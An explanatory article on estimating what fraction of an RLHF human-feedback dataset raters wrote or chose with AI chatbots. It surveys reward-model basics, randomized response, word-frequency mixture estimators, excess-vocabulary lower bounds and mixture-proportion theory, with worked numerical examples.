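# Estimating how much of a human feedback dataset was written by AI models

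## Human feedback, reward models and the fraction to be estimated

Developers of AI chatbots train them partly on human feedback, which records what people thought of a model's answers. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers from a language model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. This assumes that a person read the answers and formed an opinion. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, it has been easy for raters to paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer instead. Statisticians can try to estimate how much of a dataset was produced that way, and most of their methods come from work on peer reviews and scientific papers, where reviewers and authors are also tempted to use chatbots.

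### From comparisons to a reward model

A preference label records which of two AI responses a rater judged better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chipmaker NVIDIA collected a public set of about 40,000 compared pairs. For each pair, three to five raters independently compared two responses to the same prompt from different models. Each rater either scored the pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, or declared neither response valid. Each also wrote a one- or two-sentence justification of 10 to 50 words.

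NVIDIA then discarded every pair that any rater had called invalid. For each remaining pair, it kept the three scores that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those scores were more than two points apart. It then averaged the three scores and rounded the result. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. They were allowed to search the web but not to use language model tools.

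Other datasets contain other kinds of writing. Anthropic's early rating interface, reproduced in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), had room for notes on the conversation and a general rating of its quality. According to Cox's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026), OpenAI's contractors read a real user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several ChatGPT responses. Researchers also collect free-text survey answers from paid online workers to evaluate or train models.

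A feedback dataset often contains both choices and accompanying prose. Reward models normally train on the choices, but most methods for detecting machine text need the prose, which makes it considerably harder to estimate how much of the dataset AI models produced.

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number, the score r. The Bradley-Terry formula links scores to choices:

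$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. It is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the rater chose A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average penalty across all the labels, which is equivalent to finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

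The reward margin is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score. A label flip is a label that marks as preferred the response the human rater would have rejected. It pushes the two scores in the wrong direction, and the formula cannot distinguish it from a correct label.

### Whose judgement the labels record

A label chosen by a language model is not necessarily a bad label. Some well-known preference datasets openly use AI raters. UltraFeedback, for instance, took its judgements from GPT-4. Lambert reports that such synthetic preference data perform about as well as human data in academic comparisons, though the leading laboratories still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, concede that model-assisted answers are sometimes more accurate than human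 ones. They worry about tasks such as preference labelling, where the buyer wants to measure people's opinions. In such tasks, a chatbot's answer gives the buyer a guess at those opinions instead of a measurement of them.

The substitution also introduces biases that the buyer has not allowed for. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to respond like it. A developer who knowingly uses GPT-4 as a rater can correct for this bias, but one who has paid for human labels has no reason to check for it. A filter like NVIDIA's might not help either, since it keeps scores that agree, and raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree.

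Contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work, according to a September 2026 report, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). One of them said colleagues did it "all the time". Mercor, a company that supplies such contractors, said that its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it confirms has done it. This evidence is testimony from a handful of anonymous workers and doesn't include an estimate of how common the practice is.

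Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free text from online workers. Of those 100, 44% had seen model-written responses in their data. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the less experienced researchers had failed to notice such responses. Nine of the 155 reported using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself, which the instructions had not asked them not to do. The 44% and 60% figures include any researcher who saw the problem at least once, so a dataset in which one answer in a thousand came from a chatbot would count the same as one in which half did.

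### One item or the whole collection

It is hard to tell whether a model wrote a short piece of feedback, partly because a 30-word justification gives a detector little text to work with. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, the people who check OpenAI's contractors must not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because "They are not reliable." The checkers look instead for repetitive words, characteristic punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude from the research literature that nobody can yet reliably tell authentic answers from model-assisted ones in crowdsourced free text.

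It can be possible to estimate well what share of the items a model wrote, even when there is no good way to tell whether it wrote a particular one. Opinion researchers have understood why since the 1960s. They use a technique called randomized response to estimate how common a sensitive trait is among people who will not admit to it. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (Han and Hashimoto, 2026) sets out the technique in general form.

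Take a vote that people would rather keep secret. Each person spins a private spinner before answering. The spinner makes supporters of a party say "yes" with probability 0.75 and everyone else say "yes" with probability 0.25. The interviewer never sees the spinner. If π₁ and π₀ stand for those two probabilities and H̄ for the observed share of "yes" answers, the estimated share of supporters is

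$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{\bar{H} - \pi_0}{\pi_1 - \pi_0}$$

If 400 out of 1,000 people answer "yes", the estimated share of supporters is (0.40 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25), or 30%. A person who said "yes" has only a 56% chance of being a supporter. The estimate for the group has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, which falls below one point with 10,000 people. The larger group makes it no easier to tell how any one person votes. Weak evidence about individuals can therefore give a precise estimate for a collection, provided that the analyst knows how weak the evidence is.

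Words can serve the same purpose as the pollster's spinner. People and language models both write "commendable", but models write it more often, so the word is very weak evidence about who wrote a single review, while its frequency across thousands of reviews helps show how much of the text models wrote. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to peer reviews, treating the collection as a mixture of human and model text with different word frequencies. Unlike the pollster, who sets the two probabilities by designing the spinner, the analyst has to learn them from samples of human and model writing. If those samples do not resemble the dataset, the estimate will be wrong however many items the dataset contains.

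Han and Hashimoto designed a watermark, a statistical signal that a provider hides in a model's output, which is too faint to expose any one user but still lets an analyst estimate how common watermarked text is. At a strict privacy setting, under which the watermark could make any given text at most about 2.7 times more or less likely, their estimates on ordinary web text had a mean squared error of 0.0019, or a typical error of around 4 percentage points. On an essay task with only 100 texts and a looser privacy setting, the typical error was nearer 11 points. Unlike estimators based on ordinary word frequencies, a watermark needs the provider's cooperation.

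Computer scientists call the estimation of shares "quantification" and treat it as a separate problem from classification. The simplest method, classify and count, is to run a detector on every item and report the share it flags. The result can be right by luck. If 100 of 1,000 justifications are model-written, and a detector catches 60 of those and wrongly flags 40 human ones, the estimate is 10%, which is correct even though 80 of the detector's verdicts are wrong. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) describes this cancelling of errors.

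That estimate was accurate only by luck, though. If 300 of the 1,000 were model-written and the error rates stayed the same, the same detector would flag about 211 and report 21% instead of 30%. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), which describes a shared competition in quantification, states more generally that classify and count can be expected to do worse the more a dataset differs from the classifier's training data.

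A dataset-level estimate does not identify which labels were AI-generated. If the estimate is 20%, the buyer can refuse the batch or ask for a discount, but cannot delete those labels or dismiss the raters who submitted them.

### What the fraction counts

The contamination fraction, α, is the share of a dataset that a language model wrote or chose. This share has to be counted in some unit, and the unit varies across published figures.

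The model-written fraction, α, depends on whether it is measured by sentence, document or rater. Suppose 100 raters each write 10 three-sentence critiques, for a total of 1,000 critiques and 3,000 sentences. Half of the raters never use a chatbot. The other 50 each use one for six critiques, and it writes one sentence in each. The chatbot has then written 300 sentences, so α is 10% by sentence. Those sentences are in 300 different critiques, so α is 30% by document if a document counts when it contains any model text. α is 50% by rater if a rater counts after a single use.

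The share of raters who use AI can be smaller than the share of critiques written by AI. One prolific rater who automates everything might be 1% of the workforce and produce 20% of the critiques. Liang and colleagues mainly count sentences, because their method proved slightly more accurate that way. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), which looked for chatbot use in online surveys, counts respondents who had at least one assisted answer. Comparing figures from the two papers without converting the units would be meaningless.

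The fraction also depends on how much help makes a text count as the model's. A rater might write a critique and ask a chatbot to fix the grammar, jot down a few points for it to turn into paragraphs, or paste in the two responses and submit its verdict. Liang and colleagues tested their estimator on the first two kinds of help, using peer reviews. When they had ChatGPT only proofread human reviews, the estimate rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. To test expansion, they reduced complete human reviews to outlines, had a model expand the outlines into full reviews, and mixed the results with untouched human reviews in known proportions. The estimates closely matched the share of expanded reviews. Their α therefore largely ignores proofreading but counts expansion as model text, even though the opinions in an expanded review began with a person.

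Whether that is the right place for the line depends on what the buyer cares about. It is too lenient for a buyer concerned with compliance, because OpenAI's checkers are not allowed to use even Grammarly or AI translation when they write feedback, according to the document Cox saw. It looks too strict if the buyer wants human judgement, since a rater who uses AI to expand notes has still done the judging. But that defence has limits. Velutharambath and colleagues point out in their review of earlier work that models can change the meaning of a text even when asked only for a light edit. Xu and Malkin draw no line and count both tidying up and wholesale generation, arguing that a researcher who sees only the finished answer cannot tell them apart.

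Labels can also be bad for reasons that α doesn't measure. One contractor told Cox about choosing responses at random or picking the worst on purpose. Those labels are worthless as a guide to preferences, but they don't add to α because a human made them.

Preference data is awkward because the text and the label can come from different sources. A rater may compare two responses carefully, choose one, and have a chatbot write the required justification. Every sentence of that justification counts towards α, even though the label is a human judgement. A rater may also ask the chatbot which response is better, copy its choice, and type a sentence of explanation by hand. Judged by the text alone, α is then zero, even though the chatbot chose the label that goes into the reward model.

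## Estimating the fraction with a mixture of two word distributions

Liang and colleagues' estimator uses a mixture model, which assumes that each sentence came from either a person or a language model, and that each source uses words at its own fixed rates. An analyst who knows both sets of rates only has to estimate the share of sentences that came from the language model.

### Building the reference distributions

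The human reference distribution has to come from text that no chatbot could have helped write. Liang and colleagues used about 40,000 peer reviews, all written before ChatGPT, from the 2018 to 2022 rounds of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference whose reviews are public. At about 26 sentences per review, that makes roughly a million human sentences.

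To imitate a reviewer who leaves the whole job to a chatbot, the team gave GPT-4 the text of a paper and told it to write a review under headings such as "Summary" and "Strengths And Weaknesses". They chose the June 2023 version of the model because reviewers could have used it for the conferences the team wanted to audit. The human and machine reviews discuss the same kind of papers, which helps keep differences of topic out of the comparison. An auditor of preference data could do much the same by giving a model the rating guidelines and the pairs of responses.

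Next, for each adjective t, the analyst records p(t), the share of human sentences that contain it, and q(t), the share of model sentences that contain it. GPT-4 uses some adjectives, such as "commendable", "meticulous" and "intricate", far more often than human reviewers do. Words like these are called marker words. The estimator uses every adjective, but those that people and models use equally often have almost no effect on the result.

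If a word never occurs in the human sample, p(t) is zero, and the estimator treats any audited sentence containing that word as one a person could not have written. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) apply the estimator to scientific abstracts in *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use*. To prevent this problem, they keep only words that occur in at least five human sentences and three model sentences, and they add half an occurrence to every count.

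Liang and colleagues used adjectives because these gave the steadiest results. Nouns depend heavily on the topic, so their use can change from year to year whether people or AI models do the writing. The team also dropped any word that authors had listed as a technical keyword for their papers. When they tested the method on mixtures with a known α, the largest error was 2.4 percentage points with adjectives, 4.7 with verbs, 5.1 with adverbs and 5.8 with nouns. On real data from one 2023 conference, estimates ranged from 11.7% to 25.5% depending on which of the four vocabularies was used.

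The method records whether a word occurs in a sentence, but not how many times. The probability of a text is a product with a factor for each word, so it shrinks as the text grows. Long texts mostly repeat words they have already used, so counting each word once limits how much length alone can affect the result.

The unit is the sentence because reviewers seem more likely to let a chatbot write parts of a review than all of it.

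### From word rates to an estimate

The two tables of word rates give the probability of any sentence x under each source. For human writing it is

$$P(x) = \prod_{t \in x} p(t) \times \prod_{t \notin x} \bigl(1 - p(t)\bigr)$$

The first product covers the adjectives in the sentence, and the second covers the adjectives in the vocabulary that the sentence lacks. Q(x) is the same expression with the model's rates q(t). Each absent word is also evidence, but only weak evidence, because most sentences lack most adjectives regardless of who wrote them.

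If a share α of the sentences came from the model, the probability of seeing sentence x is (1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x). The analyst takes the logarithm of this for each of the n audited sentences and adds the results:

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\bigl((1-\alpha)\,P(x_i) + \alpha\,Q(x_i)\bigr)$$

The value of α that maximizes this sum is the maximum likelihood estimate, the share under which the observed sentences are most probable. The sum has only one peak, so a computer can find it almost instantly.

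With a vocabulary of just one marker word, the calculation fits on a line. Suppose the word occurs in 2% of human sentences and 10% of model sentences, and an auditor finds it in 3.2% of 10,000 sentences from a feedback dataset. A mixture with share α should contain the word in 2% + 8% × α of its sentences. The likelihood is highest when this matches the observed 3.2%, so

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{3.2\% - 2\%}{10\% - 2\%} = \frac{1.2}{8} = 15\%$$

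This is the pollster's calculation from randomized response, with the word in place of the spinner. Its standard error comes from the chance variation in the observed share, divided by the gap between the two rates:

$$\text{SE}(\hat{\alpha}) = \frac{\sqrt{0.032 \times 0.968 / 10{,}000}}{0.10 - 0.02} \approx 0.022$$

The estimate is therefore 15%, with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 11% to 19%. A smaller gap between the human and model rates would make the estimate less precise. If models used the word in only 4% of their sentences, the standard error at the same α would be about 7.5 points.

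### Combining many words

Using more marker words narrows the interval because they separate the two sources better. In the example, a sentence that contains the marker word is five times as probable under the model's rates as under the human rates, and a sentence without it is 0.92 times as probable. With ten such words that have the same rates and occur independently, a sentence containing exactly two of them is about 13 times as probable under the model's rates, and a sentence containing none is 0.43 times as probable.

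Using ten words reduces the standard error on 10,000 sentences from 2.2 points to about 0.8. Adding more words helps less and less. Even if an auditor knew who wrote every sentence, the standard error would be about 0.4 points, because the 10,000 sentences are only a sample of what the raters might have written.

These figures depend on the product formula's assumption that adjectives occur independently of each other once the source of a sentence is known. In practice, adjectives often occur together. Suppose two adjectives appear only as a pair, as in a stock phrase like "clear and concise", and the pair appears in 2% of human sentences and 10% of model sentences, the same rates as before. The second word adds no information, but the formula counts it as separate evidence. It predicts that both words will appear in 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, of human sentences and in 1% of model sentences.

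In purely human text, the pair occurs in 2% of sentences, 50 times the predicted rate. The estimator can account for the surplus only by attributing some sentences to the model, so it returns an α of 8.7% when the true value is zero. At a true α of 15% it returns 16.4%, and at 50% it returns 34%. Its standard error at 15% is 1.1 points, half the standard error for a single word, so the estimate looks more precise even though it is wrong.

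A vocabulary of hundreds of adjectives, most only loosely connected, should work much better than this extreme case. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their simplifying assumptions add some error. The size of that error depends on how people and models combine words, so measuring it requires tests on real text.

### Tests on mixtures of known composition

Mixing human and model text in chosen proportions produces a collection with a known α. Liang and colleagues did this with GPT-4 reviews and pre-ChatGPT human reviews, none of which they had used for the word tables. Some of the human reviews came from ICLR 2023. Others came from two conferences that were not used for the tables at all: NeurIPS 2022, another large machine-learning conference, and the 2022 Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL). The true α ran from 0% to 25% in steps of 2.5 points.

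Liang and colleagues also tried classify and count on the same mixtures, using several detectors. The best was BERT, an older and much smaller language model, which they had trained on the same reviews. The table shows some of their results as percentages of sentences.

| True α | Mixture, ICLR | BERT, ICLR | Mixture, NeurIPS | BERT, NeurIPS | Mixture, CoRL | BERT, CoRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
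| 0 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 8.0 | 11.0 | 6.1 | 10.9 | 8.4 |
| 15 | 14.7 | 11.6 | 15.4 | 8.6 | 15.0 | 11.8 |
| 20 | 19.0 | 15.3 | 19.8 | 11.3 | 19.1 | 15.5 |
| 25 | 23.3 | 18.8 | 24.1 | 13.8 | 23.2 | 18.9 |

The mixture estimator's error stayed under 1.8 points on ICLR 2023, and its largest error on any conference was 2.4 points, on CoRL. BERT's largest errors were 6.2 points on ICLR and 11.2 on NeurIPS. The paper compares the 2.4 with the 11.2 and concludes that the method cuts the error on unfamiliar conferences by a factor of 4.6, but those two figures come from different conferences. On NeurIPS, the fair comparison is 1.9 points for the mixture estimator against 11.2 for BERT, and on CoRL it is 2.4 against 6.1.

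At a true α of 5% or less, BERT's estimate was closer to the truth than the mixture estimate on all three conferences. This range matters to someone checking whether a dataset is almost entirely human. BERT's estimates also rose steadily with the true α. They were not corrected for BERT's known error rates, so the comparison is with the crudest form of classify and count.

Three detectors that the team used without training them on reviews could not estimate the fraction. One flagged about 99% of sentences whatever the true share, another flagged 0.3% or less, and the third always flagged between 10% and 13%. Liang and colleagues suspect that the developers had trained these detectors on general web text, which looks little like a conference review. Word counting also takes far less computation than BERT, with about 68 arithmetic operations per sentence compared with 2.7 billion.

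For all three conferences, the mixture estimates were too high at low α and too low at high α. Words that occur together would push the estimates in this direction, as the stock phrase example shows, though changes in reviewers' vocabulary could also contribute. For *Nature* family journals, however, the team built separate tables from those journals' own reviews, and the estimate was about 0.9 points too high at every level of α.

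When whole reviews were the unit instead of sentences, the errors were mostly larger on ICLR and NeurIPS, where they reached 2.1 points, but smaller on CoRL, where none exceeded 1.1. Accuracy alone is therefore a weak reason to use sentences. A better reason is that reviewers may use chatbots for only part of a review.

### What the intervals cover

Liang and colleagues compute a 95% interval for each estimate by bootstrapping. The analyst draws sentences at random from the audited collection, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new collection is the same size as the original. Some sentences therefore appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then estimates α for the new collection and repeats the procedure, 30,000 times in this case. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate would vary if the raters had happened to write different sentences.

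In tests, these intervals were too narrow to represent the total error. On purely human ICLR 2023 reviews, the estimate was 1.6%, plus or minus 0.1 points, which excludes the true value of zero. Across the 33 mixtures from the three conferences, only about a third of the intervals contained the true α, when about 31 should have. The bootstrap measures chance variation in the audited text, but all 30,000 resamples use the same word tables and product formula, so the intervals don't reflect errors in either.

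A theorem in the paper has the same limitation. It assumes that the analyst knows P and Q exactly, and it requires the two to differ by some minimum amount, κ, on every possible sentence. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is then no larger than

$$\frac{1}{\kappa\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many sentences halve it. It is too loose to be much use as a guarantee for any particular audit. With 10,000 sentences, a true α of 15% and 95% confidence, it only limits the error to less than 21 points, even with κ at its maximum of 1. It is useful mainly for showing that more data will eventually remove the chance error, though not an error in P or Q.

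In practice, the errors on known mixtures are a better guide to an estimate's accuracy than the intervals. If a method returns 2% on text with no AI writing, the decimal places in an estimate of around 4% mean little.

However, the known mixtures are in some respects easier to estimate than a real dataset. In the main tests, the model text came from the same model and prompt as the reference text. When the team generated the test reviews with a different prompt, the largest error rose from 2.4 points to 3.9. Real raters use many prompts and several chatbots, in unknown proportions.

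Every sentence in the main mixtures was also written entirely by a human or entirely by the model. Real raters edit what a chatbot gives them, and a half-rewritten sentence fits neither reference distribution. The team's separate tests on proofread and expanded reviews come closer to this, but the testers still chose how the model was used. The human text in the mixtures also all dates from before ChatGPT. If people have since picked up some of the words that chatbots use often, an estimator with older tables will count those words as model text. This would be hard to test, because it is difficult to find a collection of recent writing that is certainly human.

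### How researchers have reused the method

Researchers have since applied the estimator beyond peer review. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) used it on consumer complaints, press releases and job postings. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026), a dissertation by the original paper's first author, brings this work together and also covers scientific papers. It reports that the estimator's errors were below 3.3 percentage points on mixtures of corporate press releases where the AI-written fraction was known.

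Each new use needs its own reference text, which researchers have obtained in different ways. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, studied American research grants. They used abstracts from 2021 as the human text and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them to produce the machine text. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reduce each abstract to notes, then used a separate call to write a new abstract from the notes alone, so that less of the original wording would survive. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, applied word rates that earlier researchers had calculated from bioRxiv, a repository of biology preprints, to biomedical papers, and made no reference text of their own.

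The choice of model for the reference text can affect the estimate more than anything else in the calculation. When Chen and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5, the average α for the same abstracts rose from 0.238 to 0.453. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.75, so the order of the abstracts was broadly similar even though the levels were very different.

Some recent work tries to make the reference distributions fit the audited text better. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) builds a separate table for each combination of country and academic field and compares the results with those from a single pooled table. It runs both versions on papers from 2025 and on papers from 2021, where α should be zero. *Beyond Via* (2026) replaces the single machine distribution with one for each combination of model and prompt. For each word, it calculates the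 ratio of the current frequency to the frequency expected without language models, then finds the mix of sources that best explains these ratios across many words. This is closer to how people use chatbots, but it leaves more unknowns to estimate from the same data.

A more doubtful change is to calculate α for one document at a time. Qian and colleagues do this alongside their pooled estimates, and Chen and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues do it for every paper they study. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) then labels each conference paper or review as AI-assisted if its α exceeds 15%. The original paper avoided labeling individual documents for good statistical reasons.

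In the one-word example, a ten-sentence abstract written by a person has an 82% chance of not containing the marker word, which makes the estimate zero. If the word occurs once, it is in 10% of the sentences, which is the model's rate, so the estimate is 100%. Averaged over thousands of human abstracts, the estimate is about 18%. Pooling the same abstracts and estimating α once would have given an answer close to zero. A larger vocabulary makes the individual estimates less erratic, but they still cannot fall below zero, so their errors on human text cannot cancel out.

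Koshiba and Ida-Kimura (2026), in *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects*, found an error of about this size when they scored Japanese grant abstracts one at a time. Abstracts certainly written by humans had an average α of 0.149, and model-written abstracts averaged 0.888. Among abstracts for projects funded in the 2022 fiscal year, which researchers wrote before ChatGPT existed, 13.7% scored 0.5 or higher. A BERT classifier trained by Koshiba and Ida-Kimura flagged only 0.7% of the same abstracts.

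The estimates of α matched BERT's results more closely on the trend over time than on the level. Between 2022 and 2026, the average α rose by 21 percentage points, from 0.183 to 0.390, while the share that BERT flagged rose by 18.5 points.

Feedback datasets are especially prone to this problem because the justifications are so short. An auditor can avoid it by pooling text before estimating, either across a whole batch or across everything one rater has written. For a rater with 1,000 sentences and an α of 15%, the ten independent marker words from the earlier example would give a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. But a single rater's estimate can still be biased, because the human reference distribution averages the habits of thousands of writers. A rater who likes the word "commendable" would get a high estimate even without using a chatbot.

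## Estimates from excess vocabulary and from corrected classifier counts

Mixture estimates depend heavily on the sample of machine writing used to make them. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) attribute the gap between two earlier teams' estimates, 35% and 18%, to the prompts and models used to generate each team's sample. Both teams had fitted mixture models to computer-science abstracts from early 2024. Other estimators don't need such a sample, or replace the word tables with a detector whose error rates the analyst has measured.

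### A lower bound from human writing alone

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, introduced a method that needs no samples of machine-written text. They compare how often a word appears now with how often it would have appeared if its earlier trend had continued, and attribute the excess to language models.

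The unit is the document, and a document counts once if it contains the word at all. Let p be the share of human-written documents that contain the word, m the share of model-assisted documents that contain it, and q the share in the audited collection. (In the word tables of the mixture method, q was the model's rate. Here it is the observed one.) If a model helped with a share α of the documents, then

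$$q = (1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha\, m \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha = \frac{q-p}{m-p} \;\ge\; \frac{q-p}{1-p}$$

The auditor can count q and extrapolate p from older text, but m is unknown. Since m cannot exceed 1, setting it to 1 gives the largest possible denominator and so the smallest α that fits the data.

Holzwarth and her co-authors applied this to abstracts in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. They drew a straight line through the monthly frequency of the word "these" from 2018 to 2022 and extended it to December 2025. The expected frequency for that month was 33% of abstracts, but the actual frequency was 50%. Dividing the gap of 17 percentage points by the 67% of abstracts expected to lack the word gives a lower bound of 25% for the share of abstracts that were assisted. The bound is higher than the gap because about a third of the assisted abstracts would have contained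 "these" anyway, so they don't add to the gap. Kobak and colleagues had reported only the gap, which gave 13.5% of abstracts for 2024 in the published version of their paper.

A single word gives a loose lower bound, since models leave most words out of most documents. Suppose a word appears in 5% of human documents and 30% of assisted ones, and that α, the true share of assisted documents, is 40%. The word then appears in 15% of all documents, and the bound is only 11%. Now suppose the auditor has ten such words, which occur independently, and counts documents that contain at least one of them. This count includes 40% of human documents and 97% of assisted ones, and the bound rises to 38%, close to the true 40%.

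But adding too many words makes the estimate unreliable. With sixty words, 95% of human documents contain at least one, so the formula divides by less than 0.05. An error of one percentage point in the extrapolated p then changes the estimate from 40% to 51% or 23%.

### From a bound to an estimate

Holzwarth and colleagues started from 379 style words that their earlier work had found in excess. For each of 19 frequency cut-offs, they pooled all the words rarer than the cut-off and discarded the set if its bound had a standard error above 2.5 percentage points. They took the highest remaining bound as their estimate of α. The estimate for the December 2025 abstracts was 68%, compared with 25% from the word "these" alone. For whole papers it was 89%, which means that about nine in ten showed signs of a model's help somewhere in the text. The whole-paper estimates were 52% for 2024 and 77%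 for all of 2025.

They justify treating a lower bound as an estimate by noting that at the best cut-off nearly every document contains a marker word, so m must be close to 1. This argument is loose because the bound equals α × (m − p) / (1 − p), which is close to α only if m is much closer to 1 than p is. If at least one of the pooled words appears in 90% of human papers and 97% of assisted ones, nearly every paper contains a marker, but the bound is only 70% of the true α. This error makes the estimate too low, although choosing the highest of several noisy bounds pushes it up.

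The team checked the procedure on simulated data containing 100,000 documents and 500 marker words that models used between 1.5 and 6 times as often as people. The estimate came within 2 percentage points of the truth at every level of α. But the simulation supplied the human frequencies directly, so it did not test the extrapolation. It also made the words occur independently, which lets a pooled set of words cover nearly every assisted document sooner than it might in real text.

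Growth in document length can also bias the estimate. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) applied the same estimator to the full text of astronomy papers and obtained 47% for 2025. The estimator gave 51% when applied to ten words that models would not be expected to favour, such as "galaxy" and "redshift". The median paper had grown from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once.

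The 89% estimate for biomedical papers is open to the same objection. Holzwarth and colleagues also analysed random 255-word extracts, which are much less open to it. In December 2025, the estimates from these extracts were 68% for Discussion sections and 32% for Methods sections. They are lower partly because an extract can miss the passage that a model helped to write.

Neutral words and years before chatbots existed both make useful clean baselines. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, assumed that each word group would keep growing at its fastest yearly rate from 2017 to 2022. Compared with that projection, the surplus in 2024 was 5.9% to 11.2% of papers for three groups of marker words and 0.6% for the words "red", "blue" and "yellow". Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, applied the method to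 years before ChatGPT, where the answer should be zero, and got gaps between −0.8 and 2.9 percentage points for pooled words. The gap for 2026 was 33.0 points. Lee also chose the marker words using half of the journals and measured them in the other half, because a word picked for its rise in one sample will look inflated in that sample.

This method works poorly on feedback data. A 30-word justification usually contains few marker words, so m stays far below 1. If at least one of the pooled words appears in 10% of human justifications and 40% of model-written ones, a true α of 30% yields a bound of only 10%. A preference dataset that a company began collecting in 2025 also has no earlier years from which to extrapolate p.

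### What one reference sample can and cannot settle

The shortfall has a general cause. If P and Q are again the distributions of human and model writing, the texts in the audited dataset have the distribution F = (1 − α)P + αQ. An auditor with samples from F and P, but none from Q, cannot work out α however large the samples, because some of the text that looks human might have come from a model that writes like a person. A larger α with a more human-like Q would produce exactly the same F.

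The samples do limit how large the human share can be. Take any kind of text S, such as "justifications that contain a typo". Human writers alone contribute (1 − α)P(S) to its frequency in the dataset, so 1 − α cannot exceed F(S)/P(S). The kind of text with the smallest ratio gives the tightest limit, which statisticians call the maximal proportion of P in F:

$$\kappa(F|P) = \inf_{S:\,P(S)>0} \frac{F(S)}{P(S)}, \qquad \alpha \;\ge\; 1 - \kappa(F|P)$$

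The excess-word bound is a special case. If S is the set of abstracts without the word "these", F(S) is 50% and P(S) is 67%, so the human share is at most 75% and α is at least 25%.

Words that models avoid can also be used to estimate α. In Lee's data, the frequency of a plain Korean verb meaning "look into" had fallen by 2026 to about a quarter of its expected level. Taken at face value, this means that the human share is at most a quarter and α is at least 75%. That estimate may be too high, because a word noticed for having the largest drop tends to give an exaggerated measure of the decline.

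The bound equals the true α only if Q meets a condition called irreducibility, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2010 and which *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) restates. In words, the model's writing must not itself be a mixture that contains human writing. In symbols, Q is irreducible with respect to P if there is no distribution R and no γ above zero for which

$$Q = \gamma P + (1-\gamma) R$$

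In other words, Q(S)/P(S) must be able to come arbitrarily close to zero, so people must write some kind of text that the model almost never writes. Typos would qualify if chatbots never made them and raters never added any to chatbot text.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility*, work out the error when the condition fails. If β is the maximal proportion of P in Q, the largest possible human share is (1 − α) + αβ, so the auditor estimates α as α(1 − β). With a true α of 40% and a β of 25%, the auditor gets 30%. They also note that nobody can check the condition without a sample from Q. The condition very probably fails for writing assistance, because a rater who asks a chatbot to fix a comma submits text that a person could easily have written.

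A machine-written sample removes the need for irreducibility. Sanderson and Scott (2013), in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection*, prove that with samples from both sources, α can be recovered as long as P and Q differ at all. Their estimator divides the lower bound by 1 − β, which the auditor can now measure:

$$\alpha = \frac{1-\kappa(F|P)}{1-\kappa(Q|P)}$$

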